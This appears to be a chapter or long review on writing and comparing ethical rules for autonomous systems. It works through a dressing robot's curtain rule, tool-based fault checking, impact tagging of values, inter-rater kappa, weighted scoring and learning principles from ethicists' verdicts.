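Feng, Townsend and colleagues tested LEGOS-SLEEC on nine systems, including the dressing robot, a forest drone and a system that monitors drivers' attention. Eight people, among them an ethicist, a lawyer, a philosopher and a psychologist, wrote 233 rules and reviewed them by hand before anyone ran the software.

The published counts of the remaining faults differ. The study's abstract gives 62, but its results for the nine systems add up to 68 faults that the participants accepted as real. *LEGOS-SLEEC* (Kolyakov, Marsso and colleagues, 2025) gives 40 for what appear to be the same 233 rules. Depending on the count, the manual review left roughly one fault for every three to six rules.

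The detailed results include 38 insufficiencies, 20 situational conflicts, 8 redundancies and 2 cases of over-restrictiveness. There were no vacuous conflicts, probably because people notice rules that always contradict each other. The situational conflicts were harder to spot because each depended on particular values of two or three measures out of 20 or more. The dressing robot's 31 rules had one situational conflict and one insufficiency.

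The participants rejected another six reported faults, all of them insufficiencies. They sometimes needed long discussions to decide which reports to accept, for example about whether it is bad that patients can disconnect the sensors that track their health. Software can show that the rules allow this, but whether it counts as a fault depends on how much the team values patients' control over their own monitoring.

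The study is limited because its participants co-wrote the paper, although they had no part in developing the tool, and because it had no comparison group. The study shows that the tool finds real faults after a manual review, but not how much better a team does with it than without it.

The paper by Feng, Marsso and colleagues includes a small comparison, again with co-authors as participants. A lawyer and a doctor used a structured method, but no checking software, to write 57 rules for a robot that helps people with dementia. Their rules contained 24 conflicts and 12 redundancies. A philosopher and a psychologist, who did not use the method, wrote 19 rules for a lung patients' phone app, with no conflicts or redundancies. But the smaller set covered less of what its system could do. Finding no conflicts or redundancies is therefore only weak evidence in a candidate's favor, because a short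 rule set has fewer chances to contradict itself.

When both pairs swapped systems and used the method with the software, they ended up with 26 and 28 rules and no remaining faults. This took at least twice as long as the structured method alone.

### Help from language models

SLEEC-TK reports a conflict as a string of events and clock ticks, which a lawyer or carer may struggle to read. *Tool for Supporting Debugging and Understanding of Normative Requirements Using LLMs* (Kleijwegt, Getir Yaman and Calinescu, 2025) describes using a language model to explain such reports in English and suggest repairs. Two small groups of experts in fields such as law and ethics each had 25 minutes to fix four planted faults. Both groups fixed all four with the model's help, and one group took half the allotted time. Each group fixed two before time ran out when working without the model on a different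 system.

Both groups used the model first, so practice should have helped them in the unaided task, although they may also have been tired by then. Two groups are too few to support a firm conclusion, and participants had some trouble with the syntax of the model's suggestions. The trial also measured only whether the conflicts disappeared. The model may suggest removing a rule, which ends a conflict but loses whatever value that rule protected, so people need to check what each suggestion gives up before accepting it.

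Language models can also help find conflicts and redundancies that the checking software misses because it treats event names as unrelated labels. If one rule has a robot mute its notifications when the battery is low, and another has it send the user a warning, the software detects no conflict. Feng, Marsso and colleagues used a language model to suggest how the names in the nine rule sets were related. Most of the reviewers judged 53 of its 103 suggestions correct. Adding those 53 revealed six new vacuous conflicts and seven new redundancies. Nine of the 13 came from one hospital triage system, and the model suggested no relations for the dressing robot. Since about half the suggestions were wrong, people still had to review each one.

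This blind spot can also affect corrections to a rule set. The Normative Requirements Repository's *CSI Cobot*, a rule set for a factory robot that works beside people, is published with its authors' corrections. One correction has the robot ask permission when a person moves unpredictably, and stay still while it asks. Another has it move away from the person if a route is free. With both in place, the robot apparently has to stay still and move away at the same time. Software that treats "RobotMoving" and "MoveAwayFromHuman" as unrelated events would not detect this conflict.

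### The legal minimum

The law sets a minimum that no benefit can offset, so a team should use it to rule out candidates and leave it out of the score. Calinescu and colleagues list the EU AI Act and the GDPR, the EU's data-protection law, as binding on their home-care robot, which is intended for use in the EU. For the UK, they point to existing laws on healthcare, consumers and data protection.

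Article 50 of the AI Act requires anyone who deploys an emotion recognition system to tell the people exposed to it that it is operating. This duty applies to the dressing robot because it infers distress from people's voices and faces. Under the Act as adopted in 2024, the duty takes effect on 2 August 2026. Legislators could change that date, so a team should check the version in force when the robot goes into use.

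All four candidates require the robot to tell the user when software is reading their emotions. That may not be enough, because the software may also pick up a visitor's voice. The team could record the concern that the software analyses a visitor who has not been told about it, and check whether the rules prevent this. An announcement to visitors would fix the problem, but it would also reveal that the user is being monitored. The team could instead remove the emotion recognition software. Candidates 1 and 2 would still work, but candidates 3 and 4 would not, because they depend on detecting distress.

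Standards are less suitable as filters. BS 8611:2023, a British standard on the ethical design of robots, gives guidance on identifying the ethical harms a robot might cause, assessing the risks and reducing them. IEEE 7000, published in 2021, describes a process for identifying what stakeholders value, turning those values into requirements and tracking which values each requirement came from. Neither specifies how long a robot should respect a refusal of help, or when it should open the curtains. A team could probably follow both and still choose any of the four candidates, but it would have to document the harms it considered and the values behind its choice.

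## Tagging each rule with its effect on each value

Candidate rules that pass screening still affect people differently, and a team needs a written record of those differences before it can compare the rules. Townsend and colleagues make this record in the fifth stage of their procedure by giving each rule impact tags, which mark the values it helps (+) and the values it harms (−).

Taggers also grade the severity of each effect as low, moderate or high, so that a team can deal first with a rule that is likely to cause serious harm. Severity is how much of a value someone gains or loses, while salience is how much that value matters in the context. For example, someone may lose a lot of privacy and hardly mind. If taggers call an effect severe because they care about the value, the team will count that concern twice, once in the tags and again when it sets weights.

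Finally, each rule gets a label for the kind of norm behind it. One principle can lead to rules with different labels. In an example from Townsend and colleagues, the principle of dignity leads to a social rule to use someone's preferred title, a legal rule to keep their personal information confidential, and a cultural rule to help them put on religious dress. The label gives some idea of what happens when the robot breaks the rule. Breaking a social norm may embarrass someone, while breaking a legal one may lead to a court case.

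### The published tags for the curtain rule

Townsend and colleagues tag the curtain rule clause by clause. Psychological health is their name for the part of non-maleficence at stake here.

| Clause | Autonomy | Psychological health | Privacy | Explainability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| open the curtains on request | no tag | no tag | no tag | no tag |
| unless undressed: refuse and explain | − | − | + | + |
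| unless highly distressed: open | + | + | − | no tag |

Townsend and colleagues added the second minus in the middle row after the other tags, when they judged that the distress a refusal might cause was a high-severity harm. The tags therefore helped produce candidate 3 as well as describe it.

The table gives no severities, even for this harm. It also doesn't state a baseline, because the plain rule has no tags. If opening the curtains on request counts as zero, the distress exception should have no tags either, since it makes the robot do the same thing, but it has three. The tags make more sense if each row records the change from the row above, so that refusing reduces the user's autonomy and opening restores it. But then the last row needs a minus for explainability, because the robot has stopped explaining itself.

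Perhaps the tags describe each action on its own. If so, the blank under explainability is reasonable, since people seldom need an explanation for getting what they asked for. But the plain rule should then have a plus for autonomy, the value it was written to serve.

Other rules in the same table make it unclear whether a tag describes an exception or the whole rule, because neither reading fits every row. One rule tells the robot to close the curtains when dressing the user, unless the room is on the third floor or above. The exception has a plus for privacy, although it leaves the curtains open. Being high up may make the loss of privacy small, but it doesn't increase privacy. The plus would fit the whole rule, which protects people on lower floors. But if tags describe whole rules, the minus for privacy on the distress exception looks wrong, because the full rule containing that exception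 still keeps the curtains closed for undressed users who are calm.

The table also shows few negative effects. Of its 16 tags, 13 are pluses, and all three minuses belong to the curtain rule. That is the only rule the paper works through step by step, so the others may lack minuses simply because nobody looked for them. The rule to collect as little personal information as possible has a single tag, a plus for privacy. But a robot that keeps no record of a user's stiff shoulder may have to rediscover it every morning, which is uncomfortable for the user and possibly bad for the shoulder. The rule to announce emotion recognition has pluses for transparency, explainability and psychological health, although some people would find it unsettling to hear that software is analyzing their face.

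A more basic problem is that adding a clause can change the effect of an earlier one. The first exception gets a minus for psychological health because people are distressed when the robot refuses them. Once the second exception is added, the robot opens the curtains for highly distressed users, so the first exception applies only to calmer users, who may only be annoyed. The first exception keeps the same minus even though it now does less harm.

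### Tagging what the robot does in each situation

A team can avoid these problems by tagging what the robot does in each situation instead of tagging clauses. The four candidates behave identically when the user is dressed, so the team only needs to tag the situations where the user is undressed and either calm or highly distressed. For each situation, the team lists every distinct action the candidates would produce and tags each action with its effect on each value. It records zeros too, because a blank could mean either that there is no effect or that nobody considered it.

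In the table below, low severity counts as 1, moderate as 2 and high as 3. The numbers are invented for illustration. The signs for refusing, and for opening the curtains when the user is distressed, follow Townsend and colleagues.

| The undressed user is | The robot | Under candidates | Autonomy | Psychological health | Privacy | Explainability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| calm | opens | 1 | +2 | 0 | −2 | 0 |
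| calm | refuses and explains | 2, 3, 4 | −2 | −1 | +2 | +1 |
| highly distressed | opens | 1, 3 | +2 | +3 | −2 | 0 |
| highly distressed | refuses and explains | 2 | −2 | −3 | +2 | +1 |
| highly distressed | warns, then opens | 4 | +2 | +3 | −2 | +1 |

When the user is distressed, the robot does the same thing under Candidates 1 and 3, so they now correctly share a row. Under the clause-by-clause tags, one had three marks and the other had none.

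The user's distress changes only the tags for psychological health. The autonomy tags stay the same because the robot obeys or overrides the same instruction in both situations. One could argue that distress should change these tags too, since a very upset person may ask for something they would not want an hour later. A team that takes this view can change the autonomy tags without changing the rest of the table.

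In the table, zero means that the action neither serves nor damages the value. The table uses this convention because it agrees with the published signs, which give refusing to open the curtains a plus for privacy and opening them a minus. If the team instead measured everything from the moment before the request, when the curtains were closed, refusing would get 0 for privacy because nothing changes. Opening and refusing would then be two points apart on privacy instead of four, while the gap on autonomy would stay at four. A team could defend either convention, but it has to choose one before anyone starts tagging.

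The +1 for the warning is the least certain score in the table, and it is the only difference between candidates 3 and 4. "People outside may see in" describes a consequence of opening the curtains, not the robot's reason for doing it, so it is hardly an explanation in the strict sense. If privacy means control over who sees you, the benefit of the warning belongs under privacy, and that score might rise from −2 to −1. A carer might also lower the +3, expecting the warning to frighten someone who is already upset.

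The tags cover only effects on the user. A neighbour who would rather not see an undressed stranger also has an interest, and a team that wants to count that interest needs to add columns for neighbours.

The table can leave out dressed users only because the team reads the "unless" clauses as nested, so the team should record that choice with the tags. The other reading gives the last clause priority. In *Towards Incorporating Normative Requirements In Autonomous Systems Using Datalog* (2025), Mirani observes that published work switches arbitrarily between the two. Mirani chooses to give the last clause priority, but the paper's logical formula nests the clauses.

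### Values that actions promote or demote

Marking actions with plus and minus signs predates robot rules of this kind. It comes from research on argumentation, the study of how reasons support and defeat one another. Bench-Capon's *Value-Based Argumentation Frameworks* (2002) attached values to arguments and made the success of an attack on an argument depend on how important those values are. In *Value-based Argumentation*, Atkinson and Bench-Capon give the example of Sarah, who cannot afford both a holiday and a new car. The case for the car defeats the case for the holiday only if she does not prefer the holiday. So two people can agree about every effect of a choice and still choose differently without either being mistaken.

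A later model moves the values from arguments to actions. Atkinson and Bench-Capon, in *Taking the Long View*, represent the world as a set of states, with actions leading from one state to another. For each value v, a function δ labels the move from state q₁ to state q₂:

δ(q₁, q₂, v) = + if the move promotes v, − if it demotes v, and = if it does neither.

This makes the tag depend on both the action and the state it starts from, so opening the curtains needs different tags for a calm user and a distressed one. The paper notes that the function could return a number instead of a sign to allow for degrees, much as severity does.

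Comparing the states before and after an action can miss some of its effects on values. Suppose Tom enjoys fishing and Dick doesn't. The pair end up with fish whichever of them goes, but the trip promotes pleasure only if Tom goes. So a second function, ε, labels the action itself. The curtain candidates need both functions. When the user is distressed, candidates 3 and 4 both end with the curtains open and differ only in whether the robot gives a warning, so tagging outcomes alone would not distinguish them.

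In this model, labels attach to joint actions, meaning what everyone does at once. Opening the curtains exposes someone only if a neighbour is passing, so the −2 for privacy combines how bad exposure would be with how likely it is. Two taggers who picture different streets will give different numbers. Including the street in the description of the situation would help, such as "undressed and calm, window facing a bus stop".

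*Taking the Long View* is mainly about effects that appear only later. Its example is a chess player who can repeat moves for an immediate draw or make a safe move that keeps the draw available. The safe move seems to waste time if the player considers only the next position, but a player who looks one move further sees that an opponent's error would allow an easy win.

Refusing a calm user can also have later effects, because the user may become highly distressed. The robot would then still refuse under candidate 2 but open the curtains under candidate 3. If the tag for the first refusal included these later effects, the team would count the distress twice, because it already has its own rows. It is safer to tag only immediate effects and to estimate separately, using information from outside the table, how often a calm user becomes highly distressed.

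Atkinson and Bench-Capon also consider objections that no preference among values can outweigh, such as that an action is illegal or morally wrong. They doubt that this is always desirable, since people's priorities then have no effect on the decision. Legal duties, however, are meant to apply whatever people's priorities are, and a team can use the legal label in Townsend and colleagues' scheme to identify which rules to treat this way.

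### Recording the reason for a tag

A sign and a number leave out the reasons for choosing them. Silva Junior and colleagues record more of the reasoning in a form they fill in for each ethical goal of a system. The form includes the goal's source, the kind of norm, the principle, the proxy and an "added value" described in words. For the consent goal of their patient-monitoring network, the added value is preserved autonomy and less intrusion on privacy.

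The form lets readers trace a tag back to a law or a professional code and see which proxy the team used. But it doesn't record whether an effect is good or bad, or how severe it is, and its only field for effects is for benefits. Nothing prompts the team to record that respecting a change of consent might interrupt the monitoring of a sick patient, the conflict the engineers later had to negotiate. It would be easy to add a field for the goal's negative effects and whom they affect.

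Tags also tend to get separated from the rules. Silva Junior and colleagues translate goals into SLEEC rules using templates made up of events, conditions and time limits. The values remain in the goal model, so readers have to trace a rule back to find them. Calinescu and colleagues, three of whom worked on the 2022 paper by Townsend and colleagues, go from principles to proxies to rules in their newer account of elicitation. They don't mention impact tags, and their rule format has no place for them. When they shorten the ban on calling for help from four minutes to one, the rule contains nothing to show that its effect on autonomy needs reconsidering. A team that wants to keep its tags up to date has to store them beside the rules and review them after every change.

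A usable record for one cell of the curtain table might read "Undressed and calm, robot refuses; privacy +2; proxy: nobody outside can see the user; reason: ground-floor window on a busy street." Someone who disagrees can then say whether they dispute the reason, the proxy or the score.

### Checking whether two people give the same tags

If the tags depend heavily on who assigns them, so will any comparison built on them. The simplest check is to have two people tag the same cells without consulting each other. (Who should do the tagging is a question for the consultation of stakeholders.)

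Suppose an engineer and a carer each give a sign to the 20 cells in the curtain table, five actions on four values. The engineer's signs are those shown above, and the carer's are also invented. This table counts how often each pair of signs occurred:

| | Carer: + | Carer: 0 | Carer: − | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Engineer: + | 8 | 2 | 0 | 10 |
| Engineer: 0 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Engineer: − | 0 | 3 | 4 | 7 |
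| Total | 8 | 8 | 4 | 20 |

They agree on 8 + 3 + 4 = 15 cells, or 75%. Some of that agreement could be luck, so researchers often use Cohen's kappa, which allows for it. *Inter-Coder Agreement in One-to-Many Classification* gives the formula as

κ = (Pₒ − Pₑ) / (1 − Pₑ),

where Pₒ is the observed agreement and Pₑ is the agreement expected by chance, given how often each person used each category. Here the chance that both choose a plus is 10/20 × 8/20 = 0.20. For zero it is 3/20 × 8/20 = 0.06, and for minus 7/20 × 4/20 = 0.07. So Pₑ = 0.33 and κ = (0.75 − 0.33) / (1 − 0.33) ≈ 0.63. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more than chance would produce.

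Whether a kappa of 0.63 is good depends on the scale. *Inter-rater Reliability of 4-Item Arterial Doppler Waveform Classification System*, a medical study, reports its results on two scales. Landis and Koch classify 0.61 to 0.80 as substantial agreement, while McHugh, who is stricter, classifies 0.60 to 0.79 as moderate. According to *Evaluating inter-rater reliability*, McHugh thought "substantial" misleading for 61% agreement because an error rate near 40% would be serious in a clinical laboratory. That argument wrongly treats kappa as a percentage of correct answers. In the curtain example, a kappa of 0.63 goes with 75% agreement. McHugh's caution is still sensible for a robot that handles undressed people. The figure is also very uncertain because it comes from only 20 cells. The usual approximation gives a 95% interval from about 0.34 to 0.91, and even that assumes the cells are independent,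 which they are not.

The five disagreements are more useful than the kappa. Suppose three of them concern privacy. The carer gave 0 where the robot opens the curtains for a calm user, where it refuses to open them for a calm user, and where it warns a distressed user before opening them. The carer treated privacy as control, while the engineer treated it as secrecy. Averaging −2 and 0 would give −1, a score neither of them believes. They should choose a definition and tag the privacy column again.

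The fourth disagreement is about whether a calm user minds a refusal. This is largely a question of fact that the team could investigate by watching people use a prototype. The fifth is about whether a warning counts as an explanation, which is again a matter of definition. The two taggers agreed on all five tags for autonomy.

Sometimes the taggers will not agree on a definition. Atkinson and Bench-Capon (2016), in *States, goals and values*, extend their model to record explicitly that people differ over what counts as promoting a value. A design team can do the same by keeping both sets of tags and comparing the candidates under each. If the same candidate ranks first under both, the disagreement need not delay the choice.

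Kappa can also be low when agreement is high, if nearly all the tags are the same. Suppose two people each mark 19 of 20 cells with a plus and one with a minus, but choose different cells for the minus. They agree on 90% of the cells, but kappa is about −0.05 because two people who each use that many pluses would be expected to agree on 90.5% by chance. *The development and evaluation of the Patient-Controlled Admission Fidelity Checklist* reports an item with 97% agreement and a kappa of 0.027, using a version of kappa for more than two raters. A list of tags as one-sided as the one published for the dressing robot, which has 13 pluses and three minuses, would be vulnerable to the same effect.

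Agreement on severity should be measured with weighted kappa, which penalizes larger disagreements more and so suits ordered scales. Ordinary kappa treats a disagreement between −1 and −2 the same as one between −3 and +3. *Assessing human–nature connection*, which tests a tool for auditing wetlands, uses plain kappa for named categories and weighted kappa for ranked ones. It also reports percentage agreement, since percentages tend to overstate agreement and kappa can understate it. Design teams could sensibly use the same approach.

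Even perfect agreement doesn't show that the tags are right, because the engineer and the carer may both overlook the same person, such as the visitor in the next room.

### Language models as taggers

Tagging the dressing robot's 31 rules for the seven values introduced earlier would take 217 tags even if each rule applied in only one situation. A language model might be able to do some of this work. Kleijwegt and colleagues' tool uses one to explain conflicts between SLEEC rules, but it does not tag the rules' effects on values. The closest work deals with written scenarios instead of robot rules.

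*ValuePilot* (2025) comes closest to the table above. It trains a small language model to read a description of a scenario and a possible action, then give a number for each value, such as fairness or safety, that estimates how far the action helps or harms it. The same action can therefore get different numbers in different scenarios.

*Pseudo-Deliberation in Language Models* (2026) has models rate whether advice to a user should encourage (+1), discourage (−1) or be neutral towards (0) each of ten values from the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's theory. The study then tests whether the models' actual advice matches these ratings. The ratings show which values the advice should promote, according to the model, whereas impact tags show how an action affects each value. For the dressing robot, a rating would show whether the robot ought to favour privacy, and an impact tag would show whether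 closing the curtains protects it.

Human raters can face a similar ambiguity. In *Personalized Alignment of Language Models with Human Value Profiles* (2026), people rated how much emphasis a response placed on values such as the freedom to determine one's own actions. The six-point scale ran from no emphasis to very strong emphasis, so raters could not record that a response harmed a value. Emphasis can also differ from effect, as when a robot apologises at length for overriding someone's wishes but still overrides them.

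*CLASH* (2025) offers some evidence on accuracy. It used language models to match the reasons people might give in a dilemma to a list of 301 values. Two people who checked the results judged 98.77% of the chosen values relevant but only 78% comprehensive, so the models missed values that belonged more often than they picked ones that didn't. The checkers agreed less about what was missing (a kappa of 0.471) than about what was relevant (0.823).

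Missing effects are the main weakness of the published curtain tags too, so a team should not rely on a model alone to find them. A model can still suggest negative effects that people overlooked. The team should ask for its suggestions after the human taggers have finished, because two people who start from the same model-written draft will probably agree more often, which makes their kappa a poor measure of whether they would have chosen the same tags independently.

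## Turning tags into a score or an order

The simplest way to compare tagged rule sets is to count the pluses, subtract the minuses and pick the set with the highest total. With the tags Townsend and colleagues published for the dressing robot, the plain curtain rule scores 0 because it has no tags. Adding the exception for undressed users, which has two pluses and two minuses, leaves the score at 0, and adding the exception for distress raises it to 1. All five rules in the table together score 10.

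Longer rule sets tend to score higher on this count because any harmless rule raises the total. A team could gain another point by having the robot say good morning, or several by splitting a rule about clothing into one for shirts and one for trousers. The count also doesn't reflect how much each rule matters. The rule to announce emotion recognition adds 3 points and the distress exception adds only 1, although the exception decides whether a very upset person gets what they ask for.

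Dividing by the number of rules creates the opposite fault. The five published rules average 2 points each. The rule to collect as little personal information as possible has only one plus, so the average rises to 2.25 if the team deletes it.

Scoring what the robot does in each situation, using the invented tags for undressed users, avoids both faults because a rule then affects the score only if it changes the robot's behaviour. A team can use those tags to choose between candidate rules in several ways, some of which require it to decide more about how important each value is.

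### Dominance

One candidate dominates another if it is at least as good on every value in every situation, and better on at least one. Candidate 4 dominates candidate 3 because their tags differ only in the +1 for explainability that candidate 4 gets for warning a distressed user. The team can drop candidate 3 without deciding how much any value matters.

No other candidate dominates another. For a calm user, candidate 1 is better than candidate 4 on autonomy and worse on privacy. For a distressed user, candidate 2 is better than candidate 4 on privacy and worse on autonomy and psychological health. Eliminating dominated candidates will often still leave several, because drafters would seldom keep a rule that was worse in every respect.

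The only reason to reject candidate 3 is that doubtful +1. If a carer lowers the psychological health rating from +3 to +2 because the warning might frighten the user, neither candidate dominates the other, and the team has to keep both.

### A limit on severe harm

A team can also reject any candidate tagged −3 (severe harm) on any value in any situation. Candidate 2 fails this test because the robot refuses a highly distressed user, which Townsend and colleagues also judged a severe harm.

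A limit, like a minimum for each value, prevents benefits elsewhere from offsetting a severe harm, but it ignores how often the harm happens. It rules out a candidate for a −3 that occurs once in a thousand requests but not for a −2 that occurs every morning. Candidate 1 passes, although it exposes every undressed user who asks for open curtains.

The result also depends heavily on where the taggers draw the line between moderate and high. If the window faces a bus stop and they mark exposure as −3, candidates 1, 3 and 4 fail as well, since under each the robot opens the curtains on some undressed users. With no candidate left, the team would have to raise the limit or write another rule, such as one to offer a dressing gown first.

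### Strict priority among values

Under strict priority, the team ranks the values and compares the candidates on the top value, using lower values only to break ties. Philosophers call this a lexical order because dictionaries sort words the same way, by the first letter and then by the next.

The comparison needs one figure per value for each candidate, so the team has to average over situations. Suppose that 90% of the requests from undressed users come from calm people and 10% from highly distressed ones. These shares are invented too. Candidate 3 then averages 0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × (−2) = 1.6 on privacy. The other averages are:

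| Candidate | Autonomy | Psychological health | Privacy | Explainability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0 | 0.3 | −2.0 | 0.0 |
| 2 | −2.0 | −1.2 | 2.0 | 1.0 |
| 3 | −1.6 | −0.6 | 1.6 | 0.9 |
| 4 | −1.6 | −0.6 | 1.6 | 1.0 |

A team chooses candidate 1 if it ranks autonomy or psychological health first, and candidate 2 if it ranks privacy first. If it ranks explainability first, candidates 2 and 4 tie, and the next value on its list breaks the tie. Of the 24 possible rankings of the four values, 12 lead to candidate 1, eight to candidate 2, four to candidate 4 and none to candidate 3.

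Candidate 4 does badly under strict priority because it is a compromise. It comes second or joint second on three values but gets no credit for that. A small gain on the top value also outweighs any loss on the values below it. With privacy first, candidate 2 beats candidate 4 by 0.4 points of privacy, and the distress of very upset users whom the robot refuses does not affect the result.

This changes if a team applies the limit on severe harm before the ranking. The limit removes candidate 2, so a team that puts either privacy or explainability first chooses candidate 4, and the 24 rankings divide equally between candidates 1 and 4.

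### The weighted sum

A weighted sum lets a large gain on one value make up for a small loss on another. The team gives each value a weight, multiplies each tag by the weight for its value, and adds the results. It then averages over situations according to how common they are. In symbols, the score of candidate c is

S(c) = Σₛ pₛ Σᵥ wᵥ t(c, s, v),

where pₛ is the share of cases in situation s, wᵥ is the weight of value v, and t(c, s, v) is the tag for what the robot does in that situation under candidate c. The weights should come from the people affected, whom the team has yet to consult, so the ones here are only trials.

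| Candidate | All weights 1 | Privacy 2, others 1 | Autonomy 2, others 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.30 | −1.7 | 2.3 |
| 2 | −0.20 | 1.8 | −2.2 |
| 3 | 0.30 | 1.9 | −1.3 |
| 4 | 0.40 | 2.0 | −1.2 |

Candidate 4 scores highest when all weights are equal and when the weight on privacy is doubled. Doubling the weight on autonomy instead puts candidate 1 far ahead. Doubling privacy also brings candidate 2 within 0.2 points of the lead, although the robot still severely harms one user in ten under candidate 2. A team that wants to exclude such harms has to apply the limit separately.

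In every row of the tag table, the tag for autonomy is the opposite of the tag for privacy, so the two cancel when the weights are equal. Candidate 4's lead of 0.10 therefore comes only from psychological health and explainability. The equal-weight result is less informative than it looks because the conflict between autonomy and privacy, which the exceptions are meant to settle, has no effect on the score.

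Equal weights are not neutral either, because their effect depends on how the team divides up the values. If the team adds a column for dignity and gives it the same tags as privacy, the scores become those in the "privacy 2" column. The team is then counting the same exposure twice, although nobody has decided that privacy matters more.

A score also compares only the rules on the list. Suppose a fifth rule has the robot warn every undressed user who asks, calm or distressed, and then open the curtains. If the warning is worth +1 to calm users too, this rule dominates candidate 1 and scores 1.30 with equal weights, more than any of the other four. But that score depends on the doubtful +1, which now applies in every case instead of one in ten. Searching systematically for such rules is a separate problem that requires optimisation.

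### Testing the order

A team should report the weights at which the leader changes, since a single score hides how close the result is. With the weights of psychological health and explainability fixed at 1, candidate 1 overtakes candidate 4 when

3.6 × (weight of autonomy − weight of privacy) > 0.1,

so autonomy's weight has to exceed privacy's by only about 0.03. In the other direction, candidate 2 overtakes candidate 4 when privacy's weight exceeds autonomy's by more than 1.5. A useful report would therefore read: "Candidate 4 leads if privacy's weight is no more than 0.03 below autonomy's and no more than 1.5 above it, with the other weights at 1 and 10% of requests coming from distressed users."

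Few people would consider privacy two and a half times as important as autonomy, so candidate 4's lead over candidate 2 is fairly safe. But nobody can tell a weight of 1.00 from one of 1.03, so the team should report candidates 1 and 4 as level unless people clearly favour one of the two values.

The share of distressed cases affects the margin between candidates 1 and 4. If q is the share, candidate 1 takes the lead from candidate 4 when autonomy's weight exceeds privacy's by more than q / (4(1 − q)):

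| Requests from distressed users | Margin at which candidate 1 overtakes candidate 4 |
|---|---|
| 1% | 0.003 |
| 10% | 0.03 |
| 30% | 0.11 |
| 50% | 0.25 |

With equal weights, candidate 4 leads for any share of distressed users above zero. Its margin over candidate 2, the 1.5 in the report, doesn't depend on that share, because the two rules differ only for distressed users. So a team choosing between candidates 2 and 4 needn't spend money measuring how common distress is. The share would matter for the choice between 1 and 4, and an average over all customers may not fit a particular home, since someone with dementia might be distressed on half their mornings.

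The tags also need testing. One simple test is to move each tag up or down by one step, keeping the other tags fixed and the weights equal. The table allows 37 such changes, because three tags are already at the end of the scale. Candidate 4 still leads alone after 22 of them and ties for first after seven. The other eight put candidate 1 ahead, and all eight are changes to tags for calm users, who make up most of the cases. The team should therefore check the tags for calm users first.

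Some disagreements change several tags at once. The carer in the earlier exercise disagreed with the engineer about five signs, mainly because the carer treated privacy as control. If we set those five cells to 0 and keep the engineer's numbers elsewhere, candidates 1 to 4 score 2.1, −1.1, −0.6 and −0.4. Candidate 1 now wins easily. The taggers can't set their disagreement aside, because it decides which candidate wins.

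The baseline matters as much. If refusing gets 0 for privacy because the curtains were closed anyway, the scores are 0.3, −2.2, −1.5 and −1.4, and candidate 1 wins again. A sensitivity test that varies only the weights would miss this problem, so it can make a result look much more robust than it is.

After the limit removes candidate 2 and dominance removes candidate 3, the choice depends mostly on whether the robot should open the curtains for a calm, undressed adult who asks. People can answer that without numbers, and if stakeholders have a firm view, it is better evidence than a difference of 0.10.

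### Learning a principle from verdicts

A team can also derive a principle from people's verdicts about particular cases. *GenEth* (Anderson and Anderson, 2014) describes a program that does this with ethicists. The program represents each action as a list of whole numbers, one per duty, positive if the action satisfies the duty and negative if it violates it. In each case, the program compares two actions by subtracting one list from the other, and the ethicist says which action is preferable.

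Their main example is a car that can take control from its driver. The numbers below show how much better (+) or worse (−) the preferred action does on each duty:

| What the driver is doing | Preferred action | Avoid collision | Stay in lane | Respect autonomy | Keep to speed limit | Prevent harm to people |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| moving into a clear lane to avoid an object | leave the driver in control | 0 | 0 | +2 | 0 | 0 |
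| weaving in and out of the lane | take control | 0 | +2 | −2 | 0 | 0 |
| speeding to hospital with a passenger | leave the driver in control | 0 | 0 | +2 | −2 | +2 |
| braking for a hay bale with a car close behind | take control | +1 | 0 | −2 | 0 | +4 |
| speeding for no apparent reason | take control | 0 | 0 | −2 | +4 | 0 |
| failing to brake for a person | take control | 0 | 0 | −2 | 0 | +2 |

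The program begins with a principle that accepts every preference, including the wrong ones. It raises the minimum difference required on each duty until the principle rejects all the wrong preferences. If that also excludes a right one, the program adds an alternative clause to cover it. From these six cases it learned that an action is preferable if it meets any of five conditions:

- it is better by at least 1 at staying in lane;
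- it is better by at least 1 at avoiding a collision;
- it is better by at least 1 at preventing harm;
- it is better by at least 1 on speed and no more than 1 worse on harm;
- it is no more than 1 worse on lane, autonomy, speed and harm.

The program can justify a choice by listing the clause behind it and the cases that produced the clause. It also detects when two cases have the same numbers but opposite verdicts, in which case the ethicist must add a duty or widen the scale. In the curtain example, if people want the robot to refuse at one window and obey at another but the tags are identical, this check would show that the tags leave out something relevant, perhaps the bus stop.

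The learned principle can rank each of two actions above the other. This happens when a driver swerves out of the lane to avoid a pedestrian. Steering back is better for staying in lane, so it meets one of the principle's conditions for ranking it higher. Leaving the driver alone is better for preventing harm, so it meets one too. Anderson and Anderson acknowledge that six cases cannot cover everything an assisted-driving system should do, and they expect more cases to refine the result.

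They chose clauses over weights because, they say, they had earlier proved formally that fixed weights cannot capture how duties interact. For example, suppose people accept a loss of 1 on psychological health for a gain of 2 on autonomy, but reject a loss of 2 for a gain of 4. A weighted sum gives the larger exchange twice the score of the smaller one, so no weights can fit both verdicts.

The driving cases, however, don't have this problem. Giving staying in lane and preventing harm a weight of 2 each, and everything else a weight of 1, reproduces all six verdicts. If the swerving driver is scored in the same way (steering back gains 2 on lane and loses 2 each on autonomy and harm), these weights also give the sensible answer, which is to leave the driver alone. A team could try weights first and use clauses if no weights fit.

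A few verdicts may be enough for a narrow dilemma. Anderson, Anderson and Armen used the same kind of learning in MedEthEx, a prototype for medical ethics. The dilemma involved three duties with 18 possible combinations of values, and a principle learned from four training cases covered the rest.

A later project applied the approach to a robot that looks after older people. *Toward Ethical Autonomous Systems* (Anderson, Anderson and Berenz, 2017) scores six possible actions on seven duties at a moment when a reminder is apparently due. Dominance eliminates three of the actions. The other three, charging the battery, giving the reminder and looking for a task, each have scores that add up to −1. Choosing among them requires a judgement about which duty matters more, and the robot's principle selects the reminder, which honours a commitment. *A Value-Driven Eldercare Robot* (Anderson, Anderson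 and Berenz, 2018) reports using the approach in a simulated robot and a real one.

To test the learned principles, Anderson and Anderson put 28 questions from four domains to five ethicists. The ethicists agreed with the program on 123 of 140 answers, or 88%, and no majority disagreed with it on any question. But one of the five worked on the project and agreed every time. Without that person, the figure is 95 of 112, or 85%. Also, 60% of the questions were training cases, which the principles already had to get right. Agreement on those shows that other ethicists share the original verdicts, but it is little evidence of how the principles handle new cases.

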